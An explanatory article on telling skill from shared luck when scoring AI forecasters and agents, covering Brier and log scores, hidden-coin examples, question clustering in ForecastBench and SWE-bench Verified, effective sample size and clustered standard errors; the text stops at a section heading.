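# Telling skill from shared luck when evaluating AI forecasters and agents

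## How a shared factor makes a biased forecaster look skilled

An AI forecaster is a system, usually built on a large language model, that gives probabilities for future events, such as a 70% chance that a bill becomes law. Evaluators ask it many questions, wait for the outcomes and average its scores. Similarly, they judge AI agents that trade or carry out longer tasks by adding up returns or successes over many decisions. An average over several hundred items can be weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the items may depend on one common cause, a *shared factor*, such as an election or a rising stock market. A system whose bias happens to match how that factor turns out does well on all of those items, and its average can match that of a system that understands each question.

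*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that in September 2024 must forecast political and economic events of 2025. One question is whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. The answer, like those to many of the other questions, depends on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of such an event under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two according to how likely each win is. A forecaster can instead get a chance at a very high score by treating the election as already decided and answering every question accordingly.

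Suppose that student loan collections have an 80% chance of resuming if the Republicans win the election and a 30% chance if the Democrats win, and that each party is equally likely to win. The honest forecaster gives 55%, and the one that assumes a Republican win gives 80%. The U.S. Department of Education did resume involuntary collections in May 2025, so 80% was closer. The same assumption would have improved the forecaster's answers to many other questions, but it would have made most of them worse if the Democrats had won.

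### Scoring a probability

Evaluators mostly use two scores. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper on weather forecasts. Lower scores are better. On the student loan question, the 80% forecast scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and the 55% forecast scores 0.2025. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher scores are better. On the same question, the 80% forecast scores −0.22 and the 55% forecast scores −0.60. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster that gives 99% to an event that does not happen scores −4.6. The worst possible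 Brier score is 1.

Both are *proper scoring rules*. Under such a rule, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that it believes. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

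The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster that believes 55% and reports 55% can expect a Brier score of 0.2475, but if it reports 80%, it can expect a worse score of 0.31. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this property so that an agent cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its beliefs.

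Betting on the election does not improve a forecaster's expected score, but the bettor will top the table about half the time.

### The hidden coin

Paleka and colleagues reduce the election to a toy example. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Every later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin came up heads, and a 1/3 chance if it came up tails. Given the hidden result, the later flips are independent of each other. The calibrated forecaster knows the setup but not the hidden result. Since the two cases are equally likely, it gives each later flip a 1/2 chance of heads. The committed forecaster bets that the hidden coin came up heads and gives 2/3 every time.

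In the heads world, about two thirds of the flips land heads. The committed forecaster scores ln(2/3) = −0.405 on each of these and ln(1/3) = −1.099 on each of the rest, so it averages (2/3)(−0.405) + (1/3)(−1.099) = −0.637 per flip. In the tails world, the proportions swap and it averages −0.868. The calibrated forecaster scores ln(1/2) = −0.693 on every flip in either world.

| Forecast on every flip | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average of the two |
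|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (committed) | −0.637 | −0.868 | −0.752 |
| 1/3 (committed the other way) | −0.868 | −0.637 | −0.752 |
| 1/2 (calibrated) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

On average, committing lowers the score by about 0.06 per flip. But the committed forecaster outscores the calibrated one whenever more than 58.5% of the flips land heads. With ten flips, that takes at least six heads, which happens 79% of the time in the heads world and 8% in the tails world, or 43% overall.

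More flips do not help when one hidden coin governs them all, as in the middle column of the table below. In the right-hand column, someone tosses a new hidden coin before each flip, so the flips are independent. The forecasts and the probabilities for each single flip are the same in both columns.

| Number of flips | Committed forecaster wins, one hidden coin | Committed forecaster wins, fresh hidden coins |
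|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 38% |
| 100 | 48% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | less than one in a million |

The right-hand column shows the ordinary case, in which a larger test separates good forecasters from bad ones. In a typical example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. This calculation assumes the questions are independent. With one hidden coin, chance affects both the flips and which coin is behind them, and a longer test averages out only the flips. The committed forecaster's score therefore settles at either −0.637 or −0.868, and not at −0.752, the score that would show this forecaster to be the worse of the two.

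The effect also occurs under the Brier score. The committed forecaster averages 0.222 in the heads world and 0.333 in the tails world, against 0.25 for the calibrated one, and it wins when heads exceed 58.3%. The effect occurs with other odds too. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the common probability is 1/4 or 3/4. Over a long enough run, a perfect forecaster who reports 1/2 loses either to a rival who always reports 1/4 or to one who always reports 3/4. The paper also notes that in the extreme case, where all the events come out the same way, a thousand of them carry no more information than one.

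### Why a proper scoring rule does not prevent it

Propriety concerns expected scores, averaged over everything the forecaster does not know, including the hidden coin. A leaderboard shows scores after the coin has landed. In the heads world, the flips come up heads two thirds of the time, so a proper rule correctly gives the best score to the forecaster that answered 2/3. But the evaluator wants to know how the forecaster would do in general, and has seen only one draw of the shared factor.

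A calibration check, which compares a forecaster's probabilities with how often the events happened, misleads in the same way. In the heads world, events that the calibrated forecaster gave a probability of 1/2 happen two thirds of the time, so that forecaster appears badly underconfident, while the committed forecaster appears perfect.

The committed forecaster may have had good reasons to expect a Republican win, in which case its high score was no accident. Suppose an informed forecaster can see the hidden coin and gives 2/3 or 1/3 as appropriate. It scores −0.637 in both worlds and is better than every other forecaster here. But in the heads world its record is identical, flip by flip, to that of the forecaster that merely guessed, so no analysis of those scores can separate them, however many flips there are. Telling them apart requires another toss of the hidden coin or evidence about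 how the forecaster reached its view.

Many US polls in 2020 were "off in the same direction", towards the Democrats, according to a Pew Research Center assessment quoted by The Washington Times in September 2022. The Trafalgar Group, a pollster that leans Republican, had the second-lowest error in the 2020 state polls, The Washington Times reported in February 2022. Its polls missed in the November 2022 midterms, according to Campbell, who wrote a book on polling failures. On the 2020 result alone, Trafalgar could have had a better method or a lean that happened to suit that year. The 2022 miss counts against the better method, but two elections provide only two draws of the shared error.

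Leaked answers are a separate problem with separate remedies. A search engine can give a forecaster an article that already reports the outcome, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns can create an illusion of skill. A shared factor can make a biased forecaster look skilled even when no answers leak.

### Skill, luck, exposure, lean and selection

*Skill* here means performance that we would expect to recur if the shared factors were drawn again. *Luck* is the rest of the result. By this definition, the informed forecaster has skill and the committed one does not, even in a world where their scores are equal. An evaluator therefore has to infer skill rather than read it from a table of scores.

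*Exposure* is how strongly a system's score or return moves with a shared factor. The committed forecaster's score per flip drops from −0.637 to −0.868 when the hidden coin lands the other way, so its exposure is 0.231 per flip. The calibrated forecaster's exposure is zero.

A forecaster's *lean* is its average departure, in one direction, from the *baseline*, the forecast that needs no skill. Here the baseline is 1/2, and the committed forecaster leans towards heads by 2/3 − 1/2, or about 17 percentage points. Lean has to be measured in the direction in which the shared factor moves the outcomes. In the election example, a Republican win makes some events more likely and others less likely. A forecaster that has bet on the Republicans may therefore be too high on half the questions and too low on the other half, so that its probabilities of "Yes" show no lean on average. The lean appears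 only when the evaluator counts a departure as positive if it is in the direction that a Republican win would move the probability.

*Selection* is the part of a score or return that comes from telling items apart, after the evaluator has removed exposure. The committed forecaster has none, because it gives every flip the same probability. Suppose half the flips use silver coins and half use copper ones. In either world, silver coins land heads ten percentage points more often than before, and copper coins ten points less often. A selective forecaster that has noticed this, but knows nothing about the hidden coin, gives 60% for silver and 40% for copper. It does better than expected on silver and worse on copper in the heads world, and the reverse in the tails world. The two effects cancel, so it averages −0.673 in both worlds.

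That is 0.02 better than the baseline whether the hidden coin landed heads or tails, and the gain would recur. But it is small compared with what a forecaster can gain from a bias that happens to match the coin. In the heads world, the committed forecaster still scores −0.637, ahead of the selective one, so a leaderboard would rank the unskilled forecaster above the one with some skill.

The same ambiguity arises with trading agents, since a stock portfolio gains in a rising market whichever stocks the agent picks. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) found that all ten of its language-model agents gained from broad tilts towards certain kinds of stock, while nine lost money on stock selection. Finance calls exposure to these shared movements *beta* and the return left after removing its effect *alpha*.

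Some contest entrants bet on purpose, but a forecaster can end up in the committed forecaster's position without meaning to. Paleka and colleagues leave open whether current language models make one consistent bet across many questions, because the models' answers are often inconsistent with each other. A general lean toward optimism or pessimism is easier to document. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and for the probability of its reverse, which should add up to 100%. Every model had a significant bias. Fourteen were too optimistic, and the other two, both Anthropic models, were too pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7 points. The test doesn't use outcomes, so the luck of a particular year cannot affect it.

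*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) scored three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against the outcomes of 568 resolved questions. Their average probability of "Yes" was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than the share of questions that resolved "Yes". Some of that gap may come from a lean toward "Yes", and some from a period in which less happened than anyone had reason to expect. The three models' errors also had a mean correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation is automatic, because all three errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, but it still suggests that agreement among several models is weak evidence that any of them is right.

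Leans of this size matter more now that the best forecasters score so close together, because a lean can change who comes first in a season that happens to suit it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records, and cannot reject the hypothesis that the leading systems are as accurate as those people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

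## Finding the factors that questions and tasks share

Before anyone scores a forecast, the evaluator goes through the questions or tasks and writes beside each one what its result depends on. For the student loan question, the entries would include the presidential election, Education Department policy and the year 2025. Items that share an entry form a group, which statisticians call a *cluster*. The evaluator should date the list, because someone who draws up the groups after seeing the scores can usually find a grouping that supports the ranking they prefer.

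### What items can have in common

Many questions can depend on one event without resembling each other. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. One was whether a negotiated agreement would free at least ten living hostages from Gaza. Another was whether a UN count of aid trucks at the Gaza crossings would reach 2,170 in December. A lasting ceasefire would make both outcomes more likely.

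Questions can also share a template. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates some of its questions by inserting different names into fixed sentences. One template asks whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. If forecasts are due in January and the later date is in July, the answer is "Yes" almost everywhere in France. If a heat wave covers the country on the due date, most answers for the next few weeks will be "No". Another template asks whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as riots, in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. A few violent months can raise that average above the level of a typical month, so "No" is often the safer answer for many countries at once.

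A time window is easy to overlook because it covers every question in the set. Bosse and colleagues' questions were all meant to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A US government shutdown that autumn was directly relevant to several of them and stopped the collection of official data that another needed. The windows in ForecastBench also overlap, because each template question has eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

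Forecasters can share an information source. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent market price for questions from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the market price. When the price is badly wrong, those forecasts will mostly be wrong together.

For agents, the usual shared factors are the tasks' code repository, the tools and the grader. A browsing tool that cannot fill in a search form will fail on every task that needs a searchable database. Bosse and colleagues observed this limitation in most current agents. They also used AI agents to decide how their questions had resolved. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while a third copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. The first two probably made some of the same mistakes,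 so a majority vote that includes both is weaker evidence than three independent opinions. A forecaster built on the grader's own model might also make those mistakes and get credit for them.

### What ForecastBench contains

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench's question bank that dates from 2024.

| Source | Questions | Share | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests | 3,220 | 50% | Will a country have more events of one type than its recent average, or over ten times as many? |
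| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | 8% | Will a stock close higher than on the day forecasts are due? |
| Wikipedia | 428 | 7% | Will a swimming record stand, a chess rating hold or rise, or a vaccine exist? |
| FRED, a database of economic statistics | 166 | 3% | Will an interest rate or similar series have risen? |
| DBnomics, used for French weather | 52 | 1% | Will a weather station be warmer? |
| Four forecasting platforms | 2,027 | 32% | No fixed template |

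Half of the 6,402 questions in the bank came from one conflict database and used only two wordings, but Karger and colleagues drew an equal number from each source for every round so that no entrant could do well by specializing in one type. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a mix of 250 questions from the databases and 250 from the platforms, and Dominus found the same split in August 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, still listed the same five databases with fixed templates and planned to update those questions in the fall.

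If the 250 database questions still divide equally, ACLED supplies about 50 of the 500 questions in a round, a tenth instead of half. But equal division also takes about 50 questions from French weather stations, nearly all of those in the 2024 bank, and these questions depend on one another far more than questions about conflicts on different continents do.

Grouping questions by source also misses some shared factors. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that some of the platform questions concern casualties in ongoing conflicts or the price of a commodity on a given date. These belong in the same groups as questions from ACLED or Yahoo! Finance.

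### How SWE-bench Verified divides

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a test in which a model receives a report of a software problem and a copy of the code, then writes a change that must pass the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked. The tasks come from 12 repositories, all in Python. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 231 of them, or 46%. SymPy, which does algebra, accounts for 75, the next three repositories for 110, and the other seven for 84.

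An agent that solves 95% of the Django tasks and 60% of the rest scores 76% overall. It ranks above an agent that solves 75% of both, although it would do much worse on most other software. Reporting a score for each repository shows this difference, but some repositories have too few tasks for a usable score. For comparison, the SWE-bench website lists a multilingual version with 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages.

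In February 2026, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Contamination can affect many tasks from the same project at once, since a model trained on a later version of Django has seen the fixes for many Django tasks.

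### Comparing score differences within groups

The evaluator's list may include groups that don't matter and omit some that do. Once results arrive, the evaluator can test a suspected group by comparing two forecasters that answered the same questions. Subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's on each question removes much of the effect of difficulty, which would otherwise make scores on hard questions look related. The evaluator then subtracts the overall average difference from each question's difference, multiplies the results for every pair of questions in the group, and averages the products. Dividing that average by the variance of the differences gives the correlation within the group, which should be near zero if the questions share nothing that affects one forecaster more than the other.

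Suppose that 20 hidden coins of the kind described earlier each govern ten flips. The committed forecaster's log score is 0.288 higher than the calibrated forecaster's on every head and 0.405 lower on every tail, so the score differences have the same correlation as the flips. The hidden coin moves the chance of heads by 1/6 up or down, which gives a variance of 1/36, while a single flip has a variance of 1/4. Two flips under the same coin therefore have a correlation of (1/36)/(1/4) = 1/9, or 0.11. The 20 groups contain 900 pairs, so by chance alone the estimated correlation would typically differ from zero by about 1/√900, or 0.03, which is small enough for 0.11 to stand out. Five coins give only 225 pairs and a typical error of 0.07, which could easily hide a correlation of 0.11.

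With one coin the method fails completely. The coin raises or lowers all the differences together, and the evaluator removes that effect by subtracting the overall average. The remaining correlation is about zero, even though every flip depends on the coin.

The method also misses any factor that affects both forecasters equally, because it cancels in the subtraction. This is likely with two language models, because the errors of Spiro's three models were strongly correlated. Comparing each model with a fixed forecast, such as 50% on every question, avoids the problem but removes less of the effect of question difficulty.

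### Looking for groups nobody suspected

*Principal component analysis* looks for shared factors in a table of scores, with a row for each forecaster and a column for each question, without needing predefined groups. The evaluator first subtracts each question's average score from the scores in its column. The analysis then finds a weight for each forecaster and each question so that multiplying a forecaster's weight by a question's weight comes as close as possible, across the table, to that forecaster's adjusted score on that question. These weights form the first component. Further components describe the differences between the adjusted scores and these products.

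Three forecasters answer four questions. On student loans, they give the earlier figures of 80% (assuming a Republican win), 30% (assuming a Democratic win) and 55% (averaging the two), and the event happens. On a second election question, the first two probabilities are swapped, so the forecasts are 30%, 80% and 55%, and the event does not happen. They give 50%, 60% and 60% to a hurricane that arrives, and 40%, 40% and 30% to a court ruling that does not happen. The table, transposed to make it easier to read, shows each Brier score minus the average for that question, so negative numbers are better than average.

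| Question | Assumes Republican win | Assumes Democratic win | Averages the two | Question's weight in first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student loans | −0.20 | +0.25 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| Other election question | −0.25 | +0.30 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Hurricane | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Court ruling | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The first component accounts for 98% of the variation in this small table, and the two election questions have by far the largest weights. Real tables are much noisier. The evaluator reads the questions with the largest weights and judges what they have in common.

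Missing data can produce a separate component. Karger and colleagues explain that ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts on database questions with 50%, and those entries should be removed before the analysis. Forecasters that copy the market price may also show up as a group.

The analysis works only if the forecasters lean in different ways. If every model is bullish, subtracting the question averages removes most of the evidence. If one factor affects every question about equally, the first component will give all the questions similar weights. The same would happen if some forecasters were simply better than others, and you can't tell from the scores which explanation is right if the factor kept one value throughout the test.

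### Asking for conditional forecasts

An evaluator can instead ask a forecaster how its answers depend on a named factor. For student loans, the answers might be the same 80% if the Republicans win and 30% if the Democrats win, with 50% for a Republican win when asked directly. The gap of 50 points between the two conditional forecasts shows a strong dependence on the election. The forecaster's ordinary answer then shows which result it has been assuming:

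implied chance of a Republican win = (ordinary forecast − forecast if Democrats win) / (forecast if Republicans win − forecast if Democrats win).

An ordinary forecast of 55% implies a chance of 25/50, or 50%, which matches the direct answer. A forecast of 70% implies 80%, and a forecast of 80% implies certainty. A single mismatch may only reflect careless answers. But if the implied chance averages 90% over fifty questions while the forecaster says 50% when asked directly, its forecasts are betting on one election outcome much more heavily than its direct answer suggests.

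ForecastBench collected something close to this in its original rounds. Half of the 1,000 questions in each round were pairs of ordinary questions, and Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of every combination of answers. A forecaster that gives 50% to a Republican win and 40% to "Republicans win and collections resume" has implicitly given an 80% chance that collections resume if Republicans win.

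In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional questions about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed partly to misunderstand the task. It may be better to get conditional forecasts from several sources, including people. Alexander also warns that conditional forecasts need not reflect cause and effect. For example, the Democrats may win because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy may then continue. This hardly matters for grouping questions, because the election and the economy belong together whichever one influences the other.

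Conditional forecasts can reveal a dependence on a factor that took only one value during the test, because they do not use outcomes. The correlation and component methods need the factor to have varied. But someone has to name the factor before asking for conditional forecasts, and an evaluator in early 2019 would probably not have asked for forecasts conditional on a pandemic. Paleka and colleagues note that COVID-19 affected virtually every question of practical interest. Past data offer another check for stocks, interest rates and other long series. Decades of prices show that stocks tend to fall together, even if they only rose during the test.

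### Why reversing the wording is not enough

As a precaution, evaluators often word half the questions in reverse, so that half are about whether a stock will close higher and half are about whether it will close lower. This removes the advantage of a forecaster that habitually answers "Yes", but not the advantage of one that habitually expects stocks to rise. That forecaster might give 60% to "higher" and 40% to "lower", which are the same forecast. Both versions get the same Brier score, because replacing the probability p by 1 − p and the outcome y by 1 − y leaves (p − y)² unchanged.

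Suppose 65% of the stocks rise in a good period and 35% in a bad one. The average Brier scores are as follows.

| Forecaster | Good period, all questions ask "higher" | Good period, half reversed | Bad period, half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "Yes" 60% every time | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Gives a rise 60% every time | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.290 |
| Gives 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

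After reversal, the first forecaster scores worse than a constant 50% forecast in both periods, but the bullish forecaster keeps its whole advantage until the market starts to fall.

Adding questions whose answers move against the market does not remove the shared luck. A bullish forecaster will give a low probability to a rise in bankruptcies, and that forecast will also score well in a boom. An evaluator can reduce the market's effect on the score by adding questions that depend on other factors, such as court cases or hurricanes, or by asking the same questions in periods when the market behaved differently.

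### Whether automatic generation gives independent questions

If AI can write questions easily, an evaluator might hope to avoid the problem by asking questions on every topic. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, FutureSearch's summary of the work by Bosse and colleagues, reports that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, and describes the supply of questions as nearly endless.

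Bosse and colleagues' system starts from 2,500 pieces of text, or seeds: 2,000 recent news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. An AI agent with web search proposes up to seven questions per seed, and another agent makes them precise. Further agents check that each question is worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve. The seeds yielded 14,073 questions, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

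Bosse and colleagues list independent outcomes among their main aims, but none of their checks measures independence. To assess diversity, they drew 15 random pairs of questions from each of 12 topics and had a language model rate how similar the questions were. It judged 70% of the pairs completely different and found no duplicates. This is good evidence that the questions are distinct, but little evidence about whether their outcomes are linked. The set has 121 questions on Gaza diplomacy, 61 on Iran's nuclear program and 84 on hurricanes and extreme weather. An active Atlantic season makes "Yes" more likely both on whether there would be at least 15 named storms and on whether there would be at least four major hurricanes, even though these are clearly different questions.

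Some factors affect questions on many topics. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months almost always resolved "No". Overall, 29% of the questions resolved "Yes", while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. If a forecaster is too high by a constant amount b, removing the excess lowers its average Brier score by b². For an excess of 8 to 13 percentage points, that is 0.006 to 0.017. The two best models scored 0.134 and 0.149, so a general tilt toward "No" could improve a score by about as much as the gap between them. Such a tilt might well help again, since Bosse and colleagues report a similar share of "Yes" answers on Metaculus. It would still be one insight applied to hundreds of questions, and the score would make it look like hundreds of separate successes.

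When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, the model rankings were very stable, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. But each sample drew individual questions from the same autumn, so we can't infer from this how the models would rank in a different autumn.

Generating questions from news can give them a shared factor unrelated to events in the world. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often in peculiar detail, so the answer to a very specific question is likely to be "Yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such set of questions and gave it no news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Some generators add altered copies of each question that resolve the other way, which Paleka and colleagues consider only a partial fix. Adding these copies, like reversing the wording,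 balances the answers but doesn't change what the questions depend on.

Automatic generation would be more useful here if the system recorded the factors behind each question when writing it and limited how many questions could depend on any one factor. It could also replace the similarity rating with a more direct test of how much the answer to one question would change the forecast for the other. The hostage and aid-truck questions would then probably count as related.

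## Counting how much independent evidence a question set holds

After sorting the questions into clusters, the evaluator has to work out how many independent questions would provide as much evidence. This number, the *effective sample size*, determines the *standard error* of an average score, which is the typical distance between that average and the average over an endless supply of similar questions. If n independent questions have scores with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n. By convention, a lead is statistically significant when it exceeds about two standard errors.

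### The formula for equal clusters

Suppose n questions fall into clusters of m. Every score has variance σ², two scores in the same cluster have correlation r, and scores in different clusters are uncorrelated. The variance of the total score is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Each question has m − 1 partners in its cluster, so n(m − 1) ordered pairs have covariance rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

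[nσ² + n(m − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent questions would give σ²/n, so the correlated ones are worth

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

If r is 0, this is the number of questions. If r is 1, it is the number of clusters.

A set of 300 questions in 20 clusters of 15, with r = 0.3, has a divisor of 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so it is equivalent to about 58 independent questions. The standard error is √5.2 ≈ 2.3 times the naive one, and a lead that seemed to be three standard errors is only 1.3. Writing more questions about the same 20 subjects hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by r, which is about 67 here.

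| Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Effective sample size (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 15 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 66 |
| 300 | 60 | 5 | 136 |
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 188 |

If the clusters differ in size, m in the formula is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. One cluster of 110 questions and 19 clusters of 10 also make 300 questions in 20 clusters, but they count as only about 20 independent questions.

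The effective sample size describes only the variance of an average. In the hidden-coin example, the correlation of 1/9 gives a thousand flips under one coin an effective sample size of about nine, so their average has about the same variance as the average of nine flips with a fresh hidden coin each. But the committed forecaster beats the calibrated one 50% of the time over the thousand flips and only 25% of the time over the nine. With one coin, the average lands near one of two values instead of following the bell curve that the usual two-standard-error rule assumes.

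### The correlation that matters is between score differences

The r in the formula is the correlation between the numbers that the evaluator averages. In a comparison of two forecasters, these are score differences, and their correlation can be very different from that of the outcomes. Under the Brier score, if forecaster A gives probability a, forecaster B gives b and the outcome is y, A's score minus B's is

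(a − b)(a + b − 2y).

In the score difference between A and B, the outcome is multiplied by the gap between their forecasts. Suppose the outcomes in each cluster have a correlation of 0.3, and A and B always differ by ten points. If A is higher on every question, an unexpected run of "Yes" answers helps A on all of them, and the score differences also have a correlation of 0.3. If A is higher on half of each cluster and lower on the other half, the same run helps A on some questions and hurts it on others. The average correlation between score differences is then about zero, and 300 questions count as about 300 independent ones. An evaluator who used the correlation of the outcomes would wrongly discount most of that evidence.

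Scores can also be correlated when the outcomes are unrelated. For example, a forecaster that misreads a question template loses points wherever the template appears. The effective sample size of a question set therefore depends on which forecasters are being compared, and the evaluator has to estimate r for each pair by the method described earlier.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can also compute the standard error directly from the clusters, without r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. The evaluator subtracts the overall average difference between the models from each question's difference, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares. The evaluator takes the square root of that sum, then divides by n to get the *clustered standard error*. Deviations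 with the same sign within a cluster add up before they are squared, which increases the standard error, while unrelated deviations mostly cancel.

Here are twelve invented questions in four clusters, with forecaster A's lead over forecaster B on each. The average lead is 3 points.

| Cluster | A's lead on each question | Cluster average | Total deviation from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 15 |
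| Hurricanes | −1, 1, 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Court cases | 4, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stocks | 1, 3, −1 | 1 | −6 |

The naive standard error is 0.98, so the lead seems to be about three standard errors. The squared totals add up to 342, so the clustered standard error is √342/12, or 1.54.

The standard error of 1.54 is still too small, because the formula measures deviations from an average computed from the same four clusters, which makes the clusters look more alike than they are. With k equal clusters, multiplying by √(k/(k − 1)) corrects this and gives 1.78. The evaluator also needs a stricter threshold, because four clusters give only a rough estimate of how much clusters vary. The t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom gives a threshold of 3.18 standard errors for four clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty. A's lead is only 1.7 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval, the range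 of true leads that the data do not rule out at that level, runs from −2.7 to 8.7.

These corrections matter little with twenty or more clusters of similar size. They are not enough when one cluster holds a large share of the questions, because the result then depends mostly on that cluster. With a single cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the formula returns a standard error of zero even though the evidence is at its weakest.

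Some questions belong to two clusters. For example, a question on bank shares after an election depends on both the vote and the market. The evaluator can add the squared standard error clustered by election to the one clustered by market, then subtract the one clustered by each combination of election and market. This requires many clusters of each kind.

### Resampling whole clusters

Another way to estimate the uncertainty is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and calculates the average score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages serves as the confidence interval. If the questions are clustered, each draw must take a whole cluster. Drawing single questions, as Bosse and colleagues did when they tested their rankings, treats the questions as independent.

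The bootstrap also fails with few clusters. In the example, each new set consists of four draws from clusters whose averages are 8, 0, 3 and 1. None of these is negative, so no new set can show B ahead. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 6.25, which makes A's lead look significant even though it is not significant under the t distribution. Metaculus found the same problem with real scores in 2024. For a bot with the equivalent of five questions, the bootstrap gave an interval from −4 to 10, while a t-test gave one from −115 to 130.

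With very few clusters, flipping signs is safer. If the forecasters are equally good and each cluster's average is as likely to favor one as the other, every combination of plus and minus signs on the four averages is equally likely. There are 16 combinations, and 4 of them give a total at least as far from zero as the real one. The *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no true difference, is therefore 4/16, or 0.25. Four clusters cannot give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, however large the lead. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six clusters.

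### Forecasts in time order

Some forecasts overlap in time instead of falling into separate clusters. If a system forecasts a stock index four weeks ahead, and does so every week, consecutive forecasts share three of their four weeks. The usual method here is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The evaluator takes the score difference on each date and subtracts the average difference. Multiplying each deviation by the one k dates later and averaging the products gives the covariance at lag k, written γₖ. Over T dates, the variance of the average difference is then about

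(1/T) × (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γ_L).

For forecasts h periods ahead, the sum normally stops at lag L = h − 1. The evaluator divides the average difference by the square root of this variance to express it in standard errors, then compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

Suppose there are 100 weekly forecasts, and the score differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three weeks. The variance of the mean score difference is then 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times what it would be if the forecasts were independent. The 100 forecasts therefore provide as much evidence as 25 independent ones, which is also the number of separate four-week periods in 100 weeks.

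In a short series, the estimated variance can come out negative. A common remedy gives lag k a weight of 1 − k/(L + 1), but with L = 3 this lowers the multiplier in the example from 4 to 2.75, which makes the standard error 17% too small. Extending the sum to twelve lags raises the multiplier to about 3.6, but estimating the extra covariances well requires a longer series.

When many questions share a date, the evaluator should average their differences first, so that each date supplies one number. The test also assumes the average difference stays constant, which may not hold if a developer updates one of the systems halfway through. Most importantly, like the other methods that subtract the average difference, it misses any factor that lasts as long as the test, such as a market that rises throughout the 100 weeks.

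### What clustering does to tests of language models

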